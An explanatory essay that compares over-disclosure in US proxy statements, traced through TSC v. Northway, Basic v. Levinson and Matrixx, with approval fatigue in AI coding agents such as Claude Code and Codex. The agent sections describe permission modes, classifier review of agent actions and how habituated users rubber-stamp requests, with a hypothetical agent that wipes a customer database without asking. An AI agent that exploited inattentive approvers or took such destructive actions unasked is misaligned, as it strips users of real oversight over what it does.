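# The "avalanche of trivial information" argument: over-disclosure to shareholders and approval fatigue with AI agents

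## What do a shareholder's proxy statement and an AI agent's approval request have in common?

Over-disclosure means giving people so much unimportant information that the important information becomes harder to find or use. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court warned that managers who fear lawsuits might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". People who work with AI agents, which take actions for a user, now describe a similar problem. An agent that asks permission too often seems to wear out the user's attention, so the user begins to approve requests without reading them. This decline in attention as the number of requests grows is called approval fatigue.

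### The proxy statement

A large public company may have millions of shareholders, few of whom attend its meetings. The others can vote by proxy, authorising someone, usually chosen by management, to cast their votes. The proxy statement describes what they are voting on. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires one from companies that have registered their shares under the main securities statute. According to the SEC's *Proxy Statement*, a short explanation for investors, shareholders must receive the statement before any annual or special meeting, and anyone seeking their votes must first file the information with the agency.

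Management usually asks shareholders for their votes through a proxy statement. Its lawyers and finance staff draft the document, which for an ordinary annual meeting covers the board nominees' backgrounds, the pay of directors and executives, the auditor's fees and the voting procedure. Shareholders can also get their own proposals included, according to *Prepping for Proxy Season*, a primer from FINRA, which oversees US brokers. If the vote concerns a merger, the statement must also explain its terms and the board's reasons for recommending it. Some readers are individuals with a few hundred shares, and others are professionals at investment funds, who cast a large part of the votes and often buy advice from firms that specialise in analysing these documents. Somebody who owns shares in thirty companies receives thirty proxy statements, many of them within the same few months.

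All these readers depend on management for the facts, since they cannot look at the boardroom papers themselves. Rule 14a-9, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, protects them. The rule, as quoted in a later appeals court opinion on FindLaw, bars false or misleading statements about material facts in a proxy statement. It also bars leaving out a material fact "necessary in order to make the statements therein not false or misleading", or one that shareholders need to correct something they heard earlier about the same vote. In *Proxy Rules and Schedules 14A/14C*, SEC staff apply the rule to any communication that could reasonably be expected to win, block or revoke a proxy, which can include a company's public remarks about a deal.

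An omission can mislead even if every sentence is true. For example, a board might recommend selling the company and report that an investment bank finds the price fair, but leave out that the bank earns most of its fee only if the sale goes through. A shareholder who discovers this can sue before the vote to try to stop the sale, or afterwards to claim money for the loss. The claim depends on whether the missing fact was material, meaning important enough that leaving it out or misstating it can create liability. Courts judge this from the standpoint of a reasonable investor, so a fact that matters only to one shareholder for personal reasons does not count.

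### The approval request

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent as at least one generative AI model plus surrounding software that equips the model with tools to take actions at its own discretion. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the term in much the same way, for a large language model that works with non-AI software to call and run external tools. An agent can edit a file, send a message or delete a folder itself, whereas a chatbot that only writes text leaves its user to act on the answer.

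When an AI agent makes an approval request, or permission prompt, it pauses and asks its user to allow or refuse an action. NIST lists approvals for consequential actions as one way humans can oversee agents. Coding agents are the clearest example because so much of what they do consists of short typed commands.

Suppose a programmer has told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug in a website. The agent has edited a file and is about to run the project's tests. In Manual mode, the setting in which the user reviews most actions, Claude Code stops and shows a box titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands). The box contains a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, `npm test`. Below them are a notice that the command requires approval and four options.

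The first option, "Yes", runs the command, but the same request can come up again. The second, "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", runs the command and saves a rule in a settings file. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule covers `npm test` with anything typed after it, in every later session in that project. The third, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", runs the command and switches the session to a setting in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The last option is "No". If the user gives a reason, the agent receives it and continues by another route; otherwise, Claude Code stops and waits.

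Two of the four options therefore change what the user will have to review later as well as what happens now. Claude Code offers these broader approvals only when the prompt can show everything they would allow. Phones use a simpler version of this scheme, such as letting an app use the camera "only this time", and Michael and Roesner describe research designs that copy the phone's menu of always, once and never.

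The request is short, but answering it carefully can take work. `npm` is a tool for managing JavaScript projects, and `npm test` runs whatever commands the project's files list under the name "test". Normally those are tests. Clicking "Yes" takes a second, but a user who wanted to be certain would have to open the file and read the commands, and do so again whenever the file changed.

Many actions never produce a request. Even in Manual mode, Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as those that list a folder or search a file, without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also describes settings that ask less often, down to almost never. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a standard preset in which the company's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside the project folder but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Codex would therefore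 run `npm test` without asking, as long as the tests stayed in the folder and offline, while Claude Code in Manual mode would ask first.

| Setting, from most requests to fewest | What runs without a request |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Reading, editing files, and common file operations such as copying and moving |
| Codex, standard preset | Reading, editing and running commands inside the project folder, with the network off |
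| Claude Code, auto | Nearly everything, subject to the classifier's review |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no review; Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines |

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so many users no longer have to approve each action by default. Manual mode remained the default for Enterprise plans and for developers who pay for API access.

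### The threshold

In both a proxy statement and an approval request, one party holds the information and decides what to tell another party, who has to make a decision. Management knows what the investment bank will earn, and the agent's software has the exact command and the files it will touch. The shareholder has to vote, or the user has to decide whether to approve, with limited time and usually with other things to do. In both cases, a matter goes to the recipient only if its importance is above some threshold.

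The threshold for a proxy statement is materiality. Management and its lawyers have to guess in advance where a court would place it, and in *TSC* the justices had to choose between a lower and a higher version. The threshold for an agent's approval request is a set of software rules. The company that makes the agent writes the first version, and the user adjusts it, sometimes by choosing "don't ask again" in the middle of other work. Anthropic states that the Claude Code program, not the language model, enforces its permission rules, and that instructions to the model do not change what the program allows.

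Any threshold can produce two kinds of error. A miss is an important matter that the sender does not raise or the recipient does not catch, and a false alarm is an unimportant matter that the sender raises. The bank's hidden fee is a miss, while three pages on the history of the company's registered address would be a false alarm. An agent that wiped a database of customer orders without asking would produce a miss, and one that asked permission for a harmless test run the user had already approved forty times that week would produce a false alarm. Both errors remain possible when a classifier makes the decision. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may let some risky actions through and occasionally block harmless ones.

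A lower threshold for disclosure leaves out fewer important facts but lets in more trivial ones. Management's lawyers could rank every fact about a merger by importance, but they would get some of the ranking wrong, and a few facts that matter to shareholders would be well down the list. Lowering the threshold adds those facts to the proxy statement, along with everything else between the old cutoff and the new one, most of which is trivia. Raising it has the reverse effect. Reducing both errors at once requires a better ranking.

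Designers sometimes deliberately accept needless approval requests to avoid letting a dangerous command run without one. Claude Code, for example, asks for approval when it cannot fully analyse a command, and in Manual mode it always asks about a command longer than 10,000 characters. That is a sensible choice if a request only takes a moment of the user's time, but a request does more harm if it also makes the user less likely to read the next one.

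### What happens to the recipient's attention

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a signal that keeps coming without consequence, as when a household stops reacting to a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast. Rubber-stamping is approving requests without examining them, which can result from habituation, hurry, or trust in whoever is asking. A shareholder who votes with management on every item without opening the proxy statement is rubber-stamping. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason for the change that manual review "can become habitual".

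Boilerplate is standard wording that would fit almost any company, such as "A weaker economy could reduce our sales." That sentence is true, but shareholders learn nothing from it about their own company. Boilerplate is common in the risk factors, the section of a US company's annual report that lists what could harm the business or the investment. Readers who face pages of it have some reason to start skimming.

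The recipient catches an important matter only if the sender raises it and the recipient examines it. Let *r* be the share of important matters that the sender raises, and *a* the share of raised matters that the recipient examines. If the recipient recognises an important matter whenever they examine it, the share they catch is *r* × *a*. Lowering the threshold increases *r*. If *a* stays the same, the recipient catches more than before, but if *a* falls by a larger proportion than *r* rises, they catch less.

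Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, four of them dangerous. With a high threshold for requesting approval, it sends the user 20 requests. Three concern dangerous actions and 17 are false alarms, so the agent misses one dangerous action. If the user examines 90 per cent of the requests, they catch 2.7 dangerous actions on average. With the lowest possible threshold, the agent sends all 200 requests, so it misses nothing but raises 196 false alarms. To catch the same 2.7, the user now has to examine 67.5 per cent of the requests, which means reading 135 instead of 18. A user who examines only half catches two on average, fewer than before, even though the agent raised all four.

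The calculation assumes that attention falls evenly on every request. Someone who skims but stops at anything odd would do better, and someone who reads the first twenty carefully and then gives up could do much worse, depending on when the dangerous requests came. Shareholders also have a different task, since they mostly weigh many facts together instead of looking for a single bad one. Arithmetic can't show how real people's attention behaves, or whether it drops so far that raising more matters leaves them less informed.

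## Why did the Supreme Court reject the "might consider important" test?

The Supreme Court considered the materiality threshold in a dispute over the sale of TSC Industries. In February 1969, National Industries bought 34 per cent of TSC's voting shares from its founder, Charles Schmidt, and his family. Schmidt and his son promptly resigned as directors, and National's nominees came to hold five of the ten seats on TSC's board. Stanley Yarmuth, National's president, became chairman of the board, and Charles Simonelli, National's executive vice president, became chairman of TSC's executive committee.

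That October, the board approved a plan to liquidate TSC and sell all its assets to National, with National's nominees abstaining. TSC's shareholders would exchange their shares for National preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock when a company pays dividends, and warrants, which let the holder buy common stock at a set price. The plan needed the shareholders' approval, so TSC and National sent them a joint proxy statement recommending it. The statement was 80 pages long, according to the transcript of the oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). The shareholders voted in favour and the exchange went ahead.

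### The missing facts

Northway, a holding company that a retired businessman had set up to handle his personal investments, owned 200 TSC shares worth about $2,500. It sued TSC and National the day before the shareholders met. Its claim under Rule 14a-9 came down to four omissions:

- Yarmuth and Simonelli held the top posts on TSC's own board. The proxy statement gave only their jobs at National and their seats as TSC directors.
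- In reports to the SEC, both companies had stated that National "may be deemed" to be TSC's parent.
- The investment bank whose favourable opinion the proxy statement cited had valued the warrants well below their market price.
- National and a mutual fund, Madison Fund, had bought large amounts of National's common stock over the previous two years. Madison's president was also on National's payroll, for at least one day's work a month.

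Northway asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a court can grant only when the parties have no genuine dispute about any material fact. The trial judge refused, but the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit reversed his decision and held that all four omissions were material as a matter of law. It defined material facts as "all facts which a reasonable shareholder might consider important".

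### How "might" became the test

Shareholders could bring such suits only because the Supreme Court had allowed them to. *Civil Liability Under the Federal Proxy Rules* (Painter, 1986) traces the right to *J.I. Case v. Borak* (1964), in which the justices inferred it from Congress's aim of protecting investors. They regarded private suits as a necessary addition to SEC enforcement, but the Court still had to decide how much a shareholder must prove.

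In *Mills v. Electric Auto-Lite* (1970), shareholders challenged a merger because of defects in the proxy materials. The appeals court had taken the merger's fairness into account when deciding whether the defects were likely to have misled anyone. The Supreme Court rejected this approach. It held that shareholders who proved that a defect was material, and that the request for proxies was an essential step in completing the merger, did not also have to prove that the defect had decided the vote. Justice Harlan explained that a finding of materiality already meant the defect "might have been considered important by a reasonable shareholder" who was deciding how to vote. The Court used similar words two years later in *Affiliated Ute Citizens v. United States*.

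The Seventh Circuit treated Harlan's phrase as a definition. Painter reports that its judges thought a lenient standard suited the preventive purpose of the proxy rules and a policy of full disclosure. They also feared that a stricter standard would force shareholders to produce evidence that the omission had an actual effect, which the Supreme Court had just ruled unnecessary in *Mills*.

But Harlan was writing about causation in *Mills*, not defining materiality, and he used the word "might" in passing. During the argument in *TSC*, Justice Rehnquist pointed to a footnote in *Mills* in which the Court had declined to review whether the proxy statement was materially misleading. The other side had asked for that review, but the petition that brought the case to the Court had not raised the question.

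Judge Henry Friendly of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, had already reached this view in *Gerstle v. Gamble-Skogmo* (1973). He did not believe the justices had meant to define "material", and he preferred the usual test in tort law, whether a reasonable person *would* attach importance to the fact. Friendly conceded that the difference between "might" and "would" "may seem gossamer", but he thought "might" was "too suggestive of mere possibility, however unlikely". Since a company could owe heavy damages, he wanted a standard closer to probability. The Fifth Circuit sided with him in 1974. The Supreme Court took up Northway's case because the appeals courts disagreed.

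### Marshall's argument

The justices reversed the Seventh Circuit. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, and every justice who took part joined it. His case against the "might" test fills only a short passage, which contains five premises:

1. The purpose of Rule 14a-9 is to let shareholders make an informed choice. It is not merely to make sure, through the courts, that a deal was fair.
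2. Liability for breaking the rule can be very large.
3. If the threshold for materiality is too low, a company and its managers may be liable for leaving out or misstating something insignificant.
4. Managers who fear that liability may respond by disclosing everything, however trivial.
5. A flood of trivial information does not help shareholders make an informed decision.

A threshold set too low can therefore defeat the purpose of the rule. Marshall wrote that insisting on the disclosure of some facts "may accomplish more harm than good".

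The passage gives one reason about fairness and another about overload, and they need different support. The fairness reason is that it is wrong to make a company pay large damages over a trifle. It depends only on premises about liability, so it would hold even if every shareholder read every page with perfect attention. Friendly's objection in *Gerstle*, as Painter quotes it, is close to the fairness reason, since he argued from the size of the damages and how remote a mere possibility can be.

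The overload reason needs all five premises, including one about how managers behave and one about how shareholders read. Researchers could test both, but Marshall offered no evidence for either. The passage cites earlier cases but no studies, and it gives no example of a proxy statement that managers had padded out of fear. Marshall hedged the claim about managers, writing that fear "may cause" them to bury shareholders in trivial information. He hedged less about shareholders, calling the result "hardly conducive to informed decisionmaking".

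The Court could therefore have rejected "might" on fairness grounds alone. Anyone who cites *TSC* for the claim that extra disclosure harms shareholders is citing a plausible supposition by eight justices, and the outcome did not depend on whether it was true.

The supposition about managers has a clear logic. Let *p* be the probability that a court would find a fact material if management left it out, *L* the cost to management of losing the case, and *c* the cost to management of including the fact. On average, management saves money by including the fact whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose *L* is $10 million and an extra paragraph costs $1,000 to draft, check and print. Management then saves money by including any fact that has more than a one in 10,000 chance of being found material. These figures are invented, but real ones could easily be as far apart. *c* also leaves out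 the time every reader spends on the paragraph, because that time costs management nothing.

Northway's case gives some idea of *L*. Northway had only about $2,500 at stake, but its lawyer told the justices that the suit was derivative, meaning that Northway was suing on the company's behalf, and that an expert thought TSC's shares had been undervalued by at least ten dollars each. A shareholder with a tiny stake could thus expose a company to a claim many times larger than that stake.

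The "might" test makes *p* larger for minor facts, since almost any fact about a merger *might* matter to some reasonable person. A higher threshold lowers *p* but doesn't change *L*, so it shortens the document only if *p* falls below *c*/*L*. In the example above, *p* would have to fall a long way.

Marshall warned against an "unnecessarily low" standard, but a standard is unnecessarily low only if the facts it adds are not worth having. Some facts that a shareholder might consider important, but that fall short of the higher test, would have changed somebody's vote, which Marshall hardly mentions in this passage. To judge whether the higher test is worth losing those facts, a court would need an idea of how many there are and how much attention the rest of the added material takes up. Elsewhere in the opinion, Marshall did acknowledge the rule's "broad remedial purpose", and Painter reads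 the final test as an attempt to balance that purpose against the danger of too much disclosure.

The case itself is also not a good example of an avalanche. Northway's four facts would probably have fitted on one page. The proxy statement was already 80 pages long in 1969, before Harlan wrote his sentence in *Mills* and well before the Seventh Circuit turned it into a definition, so a threshold that low cannot explain its length. The Court was worried about what managers would do in later proxy statements if the definition stood, and the 1969 documents offer little evidence about that either way.

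### The "would" test

The Court replaced "might" with a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the omitted fact important to the vote. Marshall restated the test as requiring a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available.

The restatement matters in practice because it ties a fact's importance to what shareholders already know. For example, a board might not mention that its chief executive will receive a large payment if a merger goes through. That omission could be material if shareholders have no other way to learn of the payment. If the proxy statement fully describes the payment on page 10, leaving it out of the summary on page 2 may matter very little.

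The shareholder does not have to prove that disclosure would have changed anyone's vote, only that the fact "would have assumed actual significance" in a reasonable shareholder's deliberations. Someone could consider the payment important and still vote yes because the price was good. This largely answers the Seventh Circuit's worry that a stricter word than "might" would again require proof of an actual impact.

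The Court had several formulas to choose from, which run roughly from the most lenient to the strictest:

| Who proposed it | When an omitted fact is material |
|---|---|
| Seventh Circuit | A reasonable shareholder might consider it important |
| SEC, in its brief | It has a significant propensity to affect a reasonable shareholder's judgment in deciding how to vote |
| Second Circuit, in *Gerstle* | A reasonable person would attach importance to it |
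| Supreme Court | It is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important to the vote |
| TSC and National, as Northway's lawyer read their reply brief | Its obvious significance almost certainly would have turned the vote the other way |

It is unclear where the SEC's test falls in this order, and the lawyers disagreed about it. Marshall acknowledged in footnote 10 that the Court was giving content to a rule the SEC had issued under broad authority to promote "the public interest" and "the protection of investors". The SEC had also filed a brief urging the Court to affirm the Seventh Circuit's judgment. Joseph Morency, who argued for TSC and National, told the justices that neither he nor his colleagues could make sense of the test in that brief. One justice read the brief as rejecting the word "would". Harry Reese, for Northway, accepted the SEC's wording and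 saw no difference between it and the Seventh Circuit's. He conceded that he could hardly see a difference between "might" and Friendly's "would" either, and repeated Friendly's word "gossamer".

Reese was relaxed about the wording because he thought his client won under any test except the one TSC and National had proposed. The SEC took a similar position on its own test. The agency's formula was close to the Court's, which Marshall called fully consistent with a phrase from *Mills* that required a defect to have "a significant propensity to affect the voting process". But the Court clearly disagreed with the SEC about the facts, rejecting the agency's view that TSC and National had left out things so important that no trial was needed.

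The "would" test soon spread beyond proxy statements. By 1986, according to Painter, lower courts were repeating it "almost mechanically" in cases about tender offers and securities fraud. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court adopted it for fraud claims by people who buy and sell shares.

### Who controlled TSC

Marshall applied the test to Northway's omissions one at a time and then considered them together. The proxy statement prominently disclosed that National owned 34 per cent of TSC, that nobody else owned more than 10 per cent and that five of the ten directors were National's nominees. It also listed the positions those nominees held at National. A shareholder who read this knew that National had a good deal of influence over TSC. Learning that Yarmuth chaired the board and Simonelli chaired a committee might have added something, but Marshall concluded that reasonable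 people could disagree about whether it was important.

Marshall treated the SEC filings similarly. The lower courts had found a genuine dispute about whether National controlled TSC, so for summary judgment the justices had to assume that it did not. If the proxy statement had repeated the filings' statement that National "may be deemed" TSC's parent, it would also have needed a disclaimer that National might not be in control. Marshall doubted that the two statements together would have told shareholders much. This is the closest the opinion comes to identifying a specific piece of trivial information.

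Footnote 15 limits this point. Marshall wrote that if TSC and National had left out the 34 per cent stake and the five nominees, the proxy statement would have been materially misleading as a matter of law, whether or not National was in control. If the people preparing a proxy statement are unsure about control, he would not let that doubt excuse omitting facts that so obviously suggest it. Even without control, National plainly had some influence, which would be of obvious importance to TSC's shareholders. So management cannot withhold the basic facts just because their legal meaning is in dispute. In this case, the "would" test required disclosure of the facts about ownership and board seats, but left room to omit the companies' cautious legal description of them.

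Northway also argued that the purchases of National's stock suggested an attempt to prop up the price. National and Madison together accounted for 8.5 per cent of all reported trades in National's common stock between the purchase of the Schmidt family's shares and the request for proxies. The Seventh Circuit admitted that nobody had conclusively established collusion but thought the suggestion of it was enough. Marshall replied that managers would then be liable for failing to disclose something that merely looked like manipulation, even if they knew there had been none. Northway would have to prove some manipulation first. Marshall added that the SEC could still write a rule requiring companies to disclose purchases like these in every case. Managers could then follow the rule instead of guessing what a court might later find important.

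### The bank's letter

The omission that was hardest to dismiss concerned the financial terms of the exchange. The proxy statement reported an opinion from the investment bank Hornblower & Weeks-Hemphill, Noyes that the exchange was fair to TSC's shareholders. The bank based its opinion partly on the "substantial premium over current market values", the amount by which the National securities were worth more than the TSC shares they would replace. Readers could calculate the premium from a table of prices four pages later.

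On 7 November 1969, five days before the date of the proxy statement, TSC's preferred stock closed at $12 a share and its common stock at $13.25. Shareholders would get National securities worth $15.23 for each preferred share, a premium of $3.23, or 27 per cent, and $16.19 for each common share, a premium of $2.94, or 22 per cent. These values include each National warrant at its market price of $5.25.

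The bank itself had used a lower figure. Two weeks after its fairness opinion, Blancke Noyes, a partner in the bank and a TSC director, wrote to National's president that the firm had valued the warrants at about $3.50. He had already warned TSC's directors in October that the price would probably fall once National issued the additional warrants for the exchange. Reese told the justices that the number of warrants was to rise from less than half a million to three million, and that the price dropped to $3.50.

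At $3.50, each warrant is worth $1.75 less. The preferred stockholders' premium falls by the same amount, from $3.23 to $1.48 (12 per cent). The common stockholders' premium falls by $2.63, to 31 cents (2 per cent). Their loss is about one and a half times as large, which implies that they received one and a half warrants for each share. The Seventh Circuit concluded, "They chose to publish the good news and omit the bad news."

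TSC and National replied that the premium should be measured from early October, when they had set the exchange ratio. TSC's preferred stock was then selling for $11 and its common stock for $11.63. They argued that both prices had risen by November because news of the favourable terms had reached the market, so the November prices already included part of the premium. At the October prices, the exchange still offered a decent premium with the warrants valued at $3.50.

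| Prices used | Premium on TSC preferred | Premium on TSC common |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November, warrants at $5.25 | 27% | 22% |
| 7 November, warrants at $3.50 | 12% | 2% |
| Early October, warrants at $3.50 | 19% | 14% |

Under the "might" test, the $3.50 figure is easily material, because a reasonable shareholder might want to know that the bank vouching for the deal thought one of its main components was worth a third less than the price in the table.

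The "would" test is harder to apply, because the answer depends on which comparison is right. If the bank's figure cut the common stockholders' premium from 22 per cent to 2 per cent, a reasonable shareholder would almost certainly care, because 31 cents on a $13.25 share is a small gain for swapping one company's stock for another's. If the true premium was 14 per cent, the omission made a good offer look better than it was. Many shareholders would still want to know that, though some who already planned to vote in favour might reasonably think it made little difference.

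Marshall thought the letter added little about the bank's own opinion, since Noyes was only explaining how he had reached a conclusion he still held. He asked whether the proxy statement had to mention the expected fall in the warrants to clarify the words "substantial premium". To rule for Northway without a trial, the Court would have had to be certain that the proxy statement would have led shareholders to calculate the premium from the November prices, and that the difference between 27 and 19 per cent on the preferred stock, or 22 and 14 per cent on the common, was material. Marshall thought both questions were for whoever decides the facts at trial, often a jury. He wrote that deciding what a reasonable shareholder would infer calls for "delicate assessments", and that a judge should decide the question without a trial only when the answer is too obvious for reasonable people to dispute.

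The Court ruled that Northway could not win without a trial. It sent the case back for further proceedings, and a jury could still have found the omission of the letter material under the stricter "would" test.

This part of the decision works against the overload argument in a way that Marshall did not discuss. Managers drafting a proxy statement want to know which facts they can safely leave out. The Court gave them a higher threshold but left close cases to a jury, which might decide them years later. In the calculation above, *p* is lower than under the "might" test, but it is still a guess about strangers, and *L* is as large as ever. A careful lawyer drafting a similar proxy statement after 1976 would probably have included the $3.50 figure, because adding a sentence costs far less than a trial. The lawyer would have had much the same reason to include many less important facts.

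## When have courts refused the overload argument?

After *TSC*, managers still had to guess which facts a jury would later find important. Companies that had withheld awkward facts asked the courts for firmer rules, and some of the arguments for those rules drew on Marshall's warning about an avalanche of trivial information. The reasoning was that investors were better off not hearing about tentative or doubtful matters they might misread.

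This goes further than Marshall, who worried about the volume of trivia. A fact can be hard to interpret without being trivial, and disclosing it may take only a sentence.

### Merger talks

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the argument in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). In September 1976, Combustion Engineering began discussing a possible merger with Basic's directors and officers. Over the next two years, Basic publicly denied three times that merger talks were under way or that it knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978, it announced that it had accepted Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities.

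Basic wanted the Court to adopt the "agreement-in-principle" rule, which several appeals courts already used. Under this rule, merger talks become material only when the two companies have agreed on the price and structure of the deal. Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out in his opinion that a company could then withhold or even misrepresent anything that happened before that agreement without breaking Rule 10b-5.

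Supporters of the rule argued that merger talks often collapse, so announcing them could give investors false hope. Blackmun traced this argument to the concern in *TSC* about overwhelming investors. He answered by quoting a lower court, which had said the argument "assumes that investors are nitwits", unable to understand, even when told, that a merger can fail. He wrote that Congress had chosen disclosure over the "paternalistic withholding of accurate information". In his view, the materiality requirement was there to remove "essentially useless information", meaning facts that would make no real difference to a sensible investor who already knew the rest.

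The agreement-in-principle rule sorts facts by how far the talks have progressed, which is a poor guide to how much those facts matter to someone deciding whether to sell. Blackmun thought the two other arguments for the rule didn't address this problem. One was that secrecy protects negotiations, but Basic had chosen to speak, and the case was only about whether its statements were accurate and complete. The other was that managers need a clear rule. Blackmun replied that this served "the comfort of corporate managers", and that any rule that makes a single event decisive will cover too much or too little.

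The Court told judges and juries to weigh an uncertain event's probability against its magnitude for the company. Suppose a share trades at $30 and a buyer is discussing $46. If the talks have a one in four chance of succeeding, they are worth about $4 a share on average, or 13 per cent of the price. Few sellers would consider that trivial, even though the talks will probably fail. The Court did not intend a literal formula, and it quoted an advisory committee's warning to the SEC against looking for one. It suggested judging how likely a deal was from signs such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations.

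Blackmun also rejected the opposite shortcut, the appeals court's view that once a company denies having merger talks, the talks become material because the denial is false. He wrote that a false statement about something insignificant does not break the rule, so the materiality requirement still protected companies from liability over trifles. Marshall joined the opinion, and all six justices who took part agreed on materiality. They sent the case back to the lower courts to apply the new test.

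### Where the "nitwits" line came from

Blackmun took his line from a case that the investor, Arnold Flamm, lost. In December 1975, General Cable announced a bid of $17 a share for Microdot, whose shares had been trading at $11.75. Microdot publicly called the price inadequate, while its investment bank approached more than 100 firms seeking a better offer. Flamm sold his shares on 29 December for about $17.38. Four weeks later, Northwest Industries announced a deal at $21, and Flamm sued because Microdot had not told shareholders about the search.

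In *Flamm v. Eberstadt* (1987), Judge Easterbrook rejected the argument that news of merger talks would have confused investors. He reasoned that almost every corporate venture may go well or badly, so a company that kept uncertain matters from investors would also have to keep quiet about new plants, products and managers. He accepted that some unsophisticated people would mistake merger talks for a finished merger, but doubted that such people followed contested takeovers day by day.

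Easterbrook adopted the agreement-in-principle rule anyway, for reasons unrelated to overload. A buyer who fears that publicity will attract rivals may offer less or not bid at all, which hurts the shareholders. He also thought that without a clear rule, investors could always say that the company should have spoken a little sooner.

*Basic* rejected the rule but still let companies keep a good deal secret. A company with no duty to speak can say nothing, and Blackmun treated "no comment" as generally equivalent to silence. Easterbrook had already pointed out that if a company normally denies false rumours and then says "no comment", investors will guess the truth. Blackmun responded in a footnote, suggesting that companies could adopt other policies and that any exception was a matter for Congress. A company may therefore find it awkward to keep its talks confidential, but it can't lie about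 them and then argue that the truth would have been too confusing.

The two judges' confidence in investors rested on common sense, as did Marshall's worry about them. The judges could also rely on professional traders to do much of the reading. Elsewhere in *Basic*, the majority presumed that the price of a widely traded share reflects most public information, because market professionals consider most of the important announcements. If that is right, the price partly protects a small investor who never opens a document. The price is less help to a shareholder voting on a merger, so the overload argument is stronger for proxy statements, where Marshall made it, than for announcements to people trading shares.

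### Complaints about a cold remedy

Matrixx Initiatives made Zicam, a cold remedy that some users blamed for their loss of smell. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011), the company gave the public only favourable information about the product. It warned investors that lawsuits were possible but, according to the shareholders who sued, did not say that users had already filed some.

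The trial judge dismissed the shareholders' claim because the complaints did not amount to statistically significant evidence against Zicam. A link between a product and an illness is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a pattern that strong. Matrixx wanted the Supreme Court to make statistical significance the threshold for materiality, and argued that disclosing reports below that threshold would bury shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information.

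The argument was stronger here than in *Basic*. Companies that sell medicines to many people can expect a steady flow of complaints, often about illnesses the medicine did not cause. Colds, for example, can dull the sense of smell. A company that passed every complaint on to its investors would come close to producing Marshall's avalanche.

In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Court unanimously refused to make statistical significance the test of materiality. *High Court Rejects "Statistical Significance" Materiality Argument* (2011), on Jim Hamilton's blog, reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the company's rule would "artificially exclude" information that investors would otherwise consider significant. The reasoning follows from *Basic*. Suppose a product brings in half of a company's sales, and early complaints suggest a 20 per cent chance that the company will have to withdraw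 it. The expected loss is 10 per cent of sales, and investors would want to know that long before anyone had enough data to prove a link between the product and the complaints.

But Sotomayor kept part of the overload argument. The existence of complaints alone does not make them material. "Something more is needed", she wrote, and it can come from the complaints' source, content and context. The trade publication HBW Insight (2011) reports that the Court also aimed to prevent an avalanche of trivial information, so a company does not have to disclose every complaint. According to Jim Hamilton's blog, the Court also agreed with the SEC that the harm from setting the liability threshold too low deserves consideration.

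HBW Insight described the decision as lowering the threshold for disclosure. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws*, wrote that the Court had reaffirmed its existing test. That seems more accurate, because companies lost a possible defence but the "would" test did not change. Akin Gump also noted that companies have no general duty to disclose everything material, but must do so when silence would make their other statements misleading. Matrixx had been telling investors good news about Zicam. The ruling let the shareholders' suit go ahead without deciding whether they would win it.

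### Facts that companies disclose but readers miss

Under the "buried facts" doctrine, courts can also find a disclosure inadequate if it puts an important fact where shareholders are unlikely to notice it. *Buried facts doctrine in securities regulation* (2015), a newspaper law column in Inquirer Business, explains that the doctrine applies when a company hides a fact in a very long document or releases it in pieces, so that a reasonable investor fails to see what the pieces mean together.

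In *Kas v. Financial General Bankshares*, Wald (1986) set out a test that later courts have echoed. A group of investors had bought control of a bank holding company and wanted to remove its remaining public shareholders. Two of the company's directors, Clark Clifford and Robert Altman, were also lawyers for the investors and officers of the companies the investors had used to buy control. The proxy statement disclosed these roles on several pages and gave some details only in its annexes.

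Judge Wald agreed that a company cannot satisfy the law by releasing facts piecemeal if shareholders need to see them together. But a shareholder who makes this claim must show "some conceivable danger" that a reasonable reader would miss the connection, and she found none. The main text already made it obvious that Clifford and Altman had close ties to the buyers. Wald also noted that grouping everything about these two directors, as the shareholders wanted, would have split up the discussion of the other eight and made it harder to see that at least half the board had some connection to the investors.

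Greco's *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (2017) traces the doctrine through a federal case and a series of decisions in Delaware, whose courts hear many merger disputes. All the cases in the table except *Kas* come from his account.

| Case | Where the company or its adviser put the fact | Court's view |
|---|---|---|
| *Blanchette* (1977) | A footnote near the end of a prospectus, which reported that the voting rules described in the summary and main text were no longer valid | Misleading |
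| *Weingarden* (1985) | Recent stock options on pages 30 and 31 of the proxy statement | Adequate |
| *Kas* (1986) | Directors' roles over several pages and in annexes | Adequate |
| *TCG* (1990) | Pending litigation in a footnote, and in an annual report attached to the proxy statement | Adequate |
| *Cinerama* (1991) | Each director's shareholding in an exhibit | Adequate |
| *Columbia Pipeline* (2017) | An adviser's stake in the buyer, in a separate 319-page filing | Adequate |
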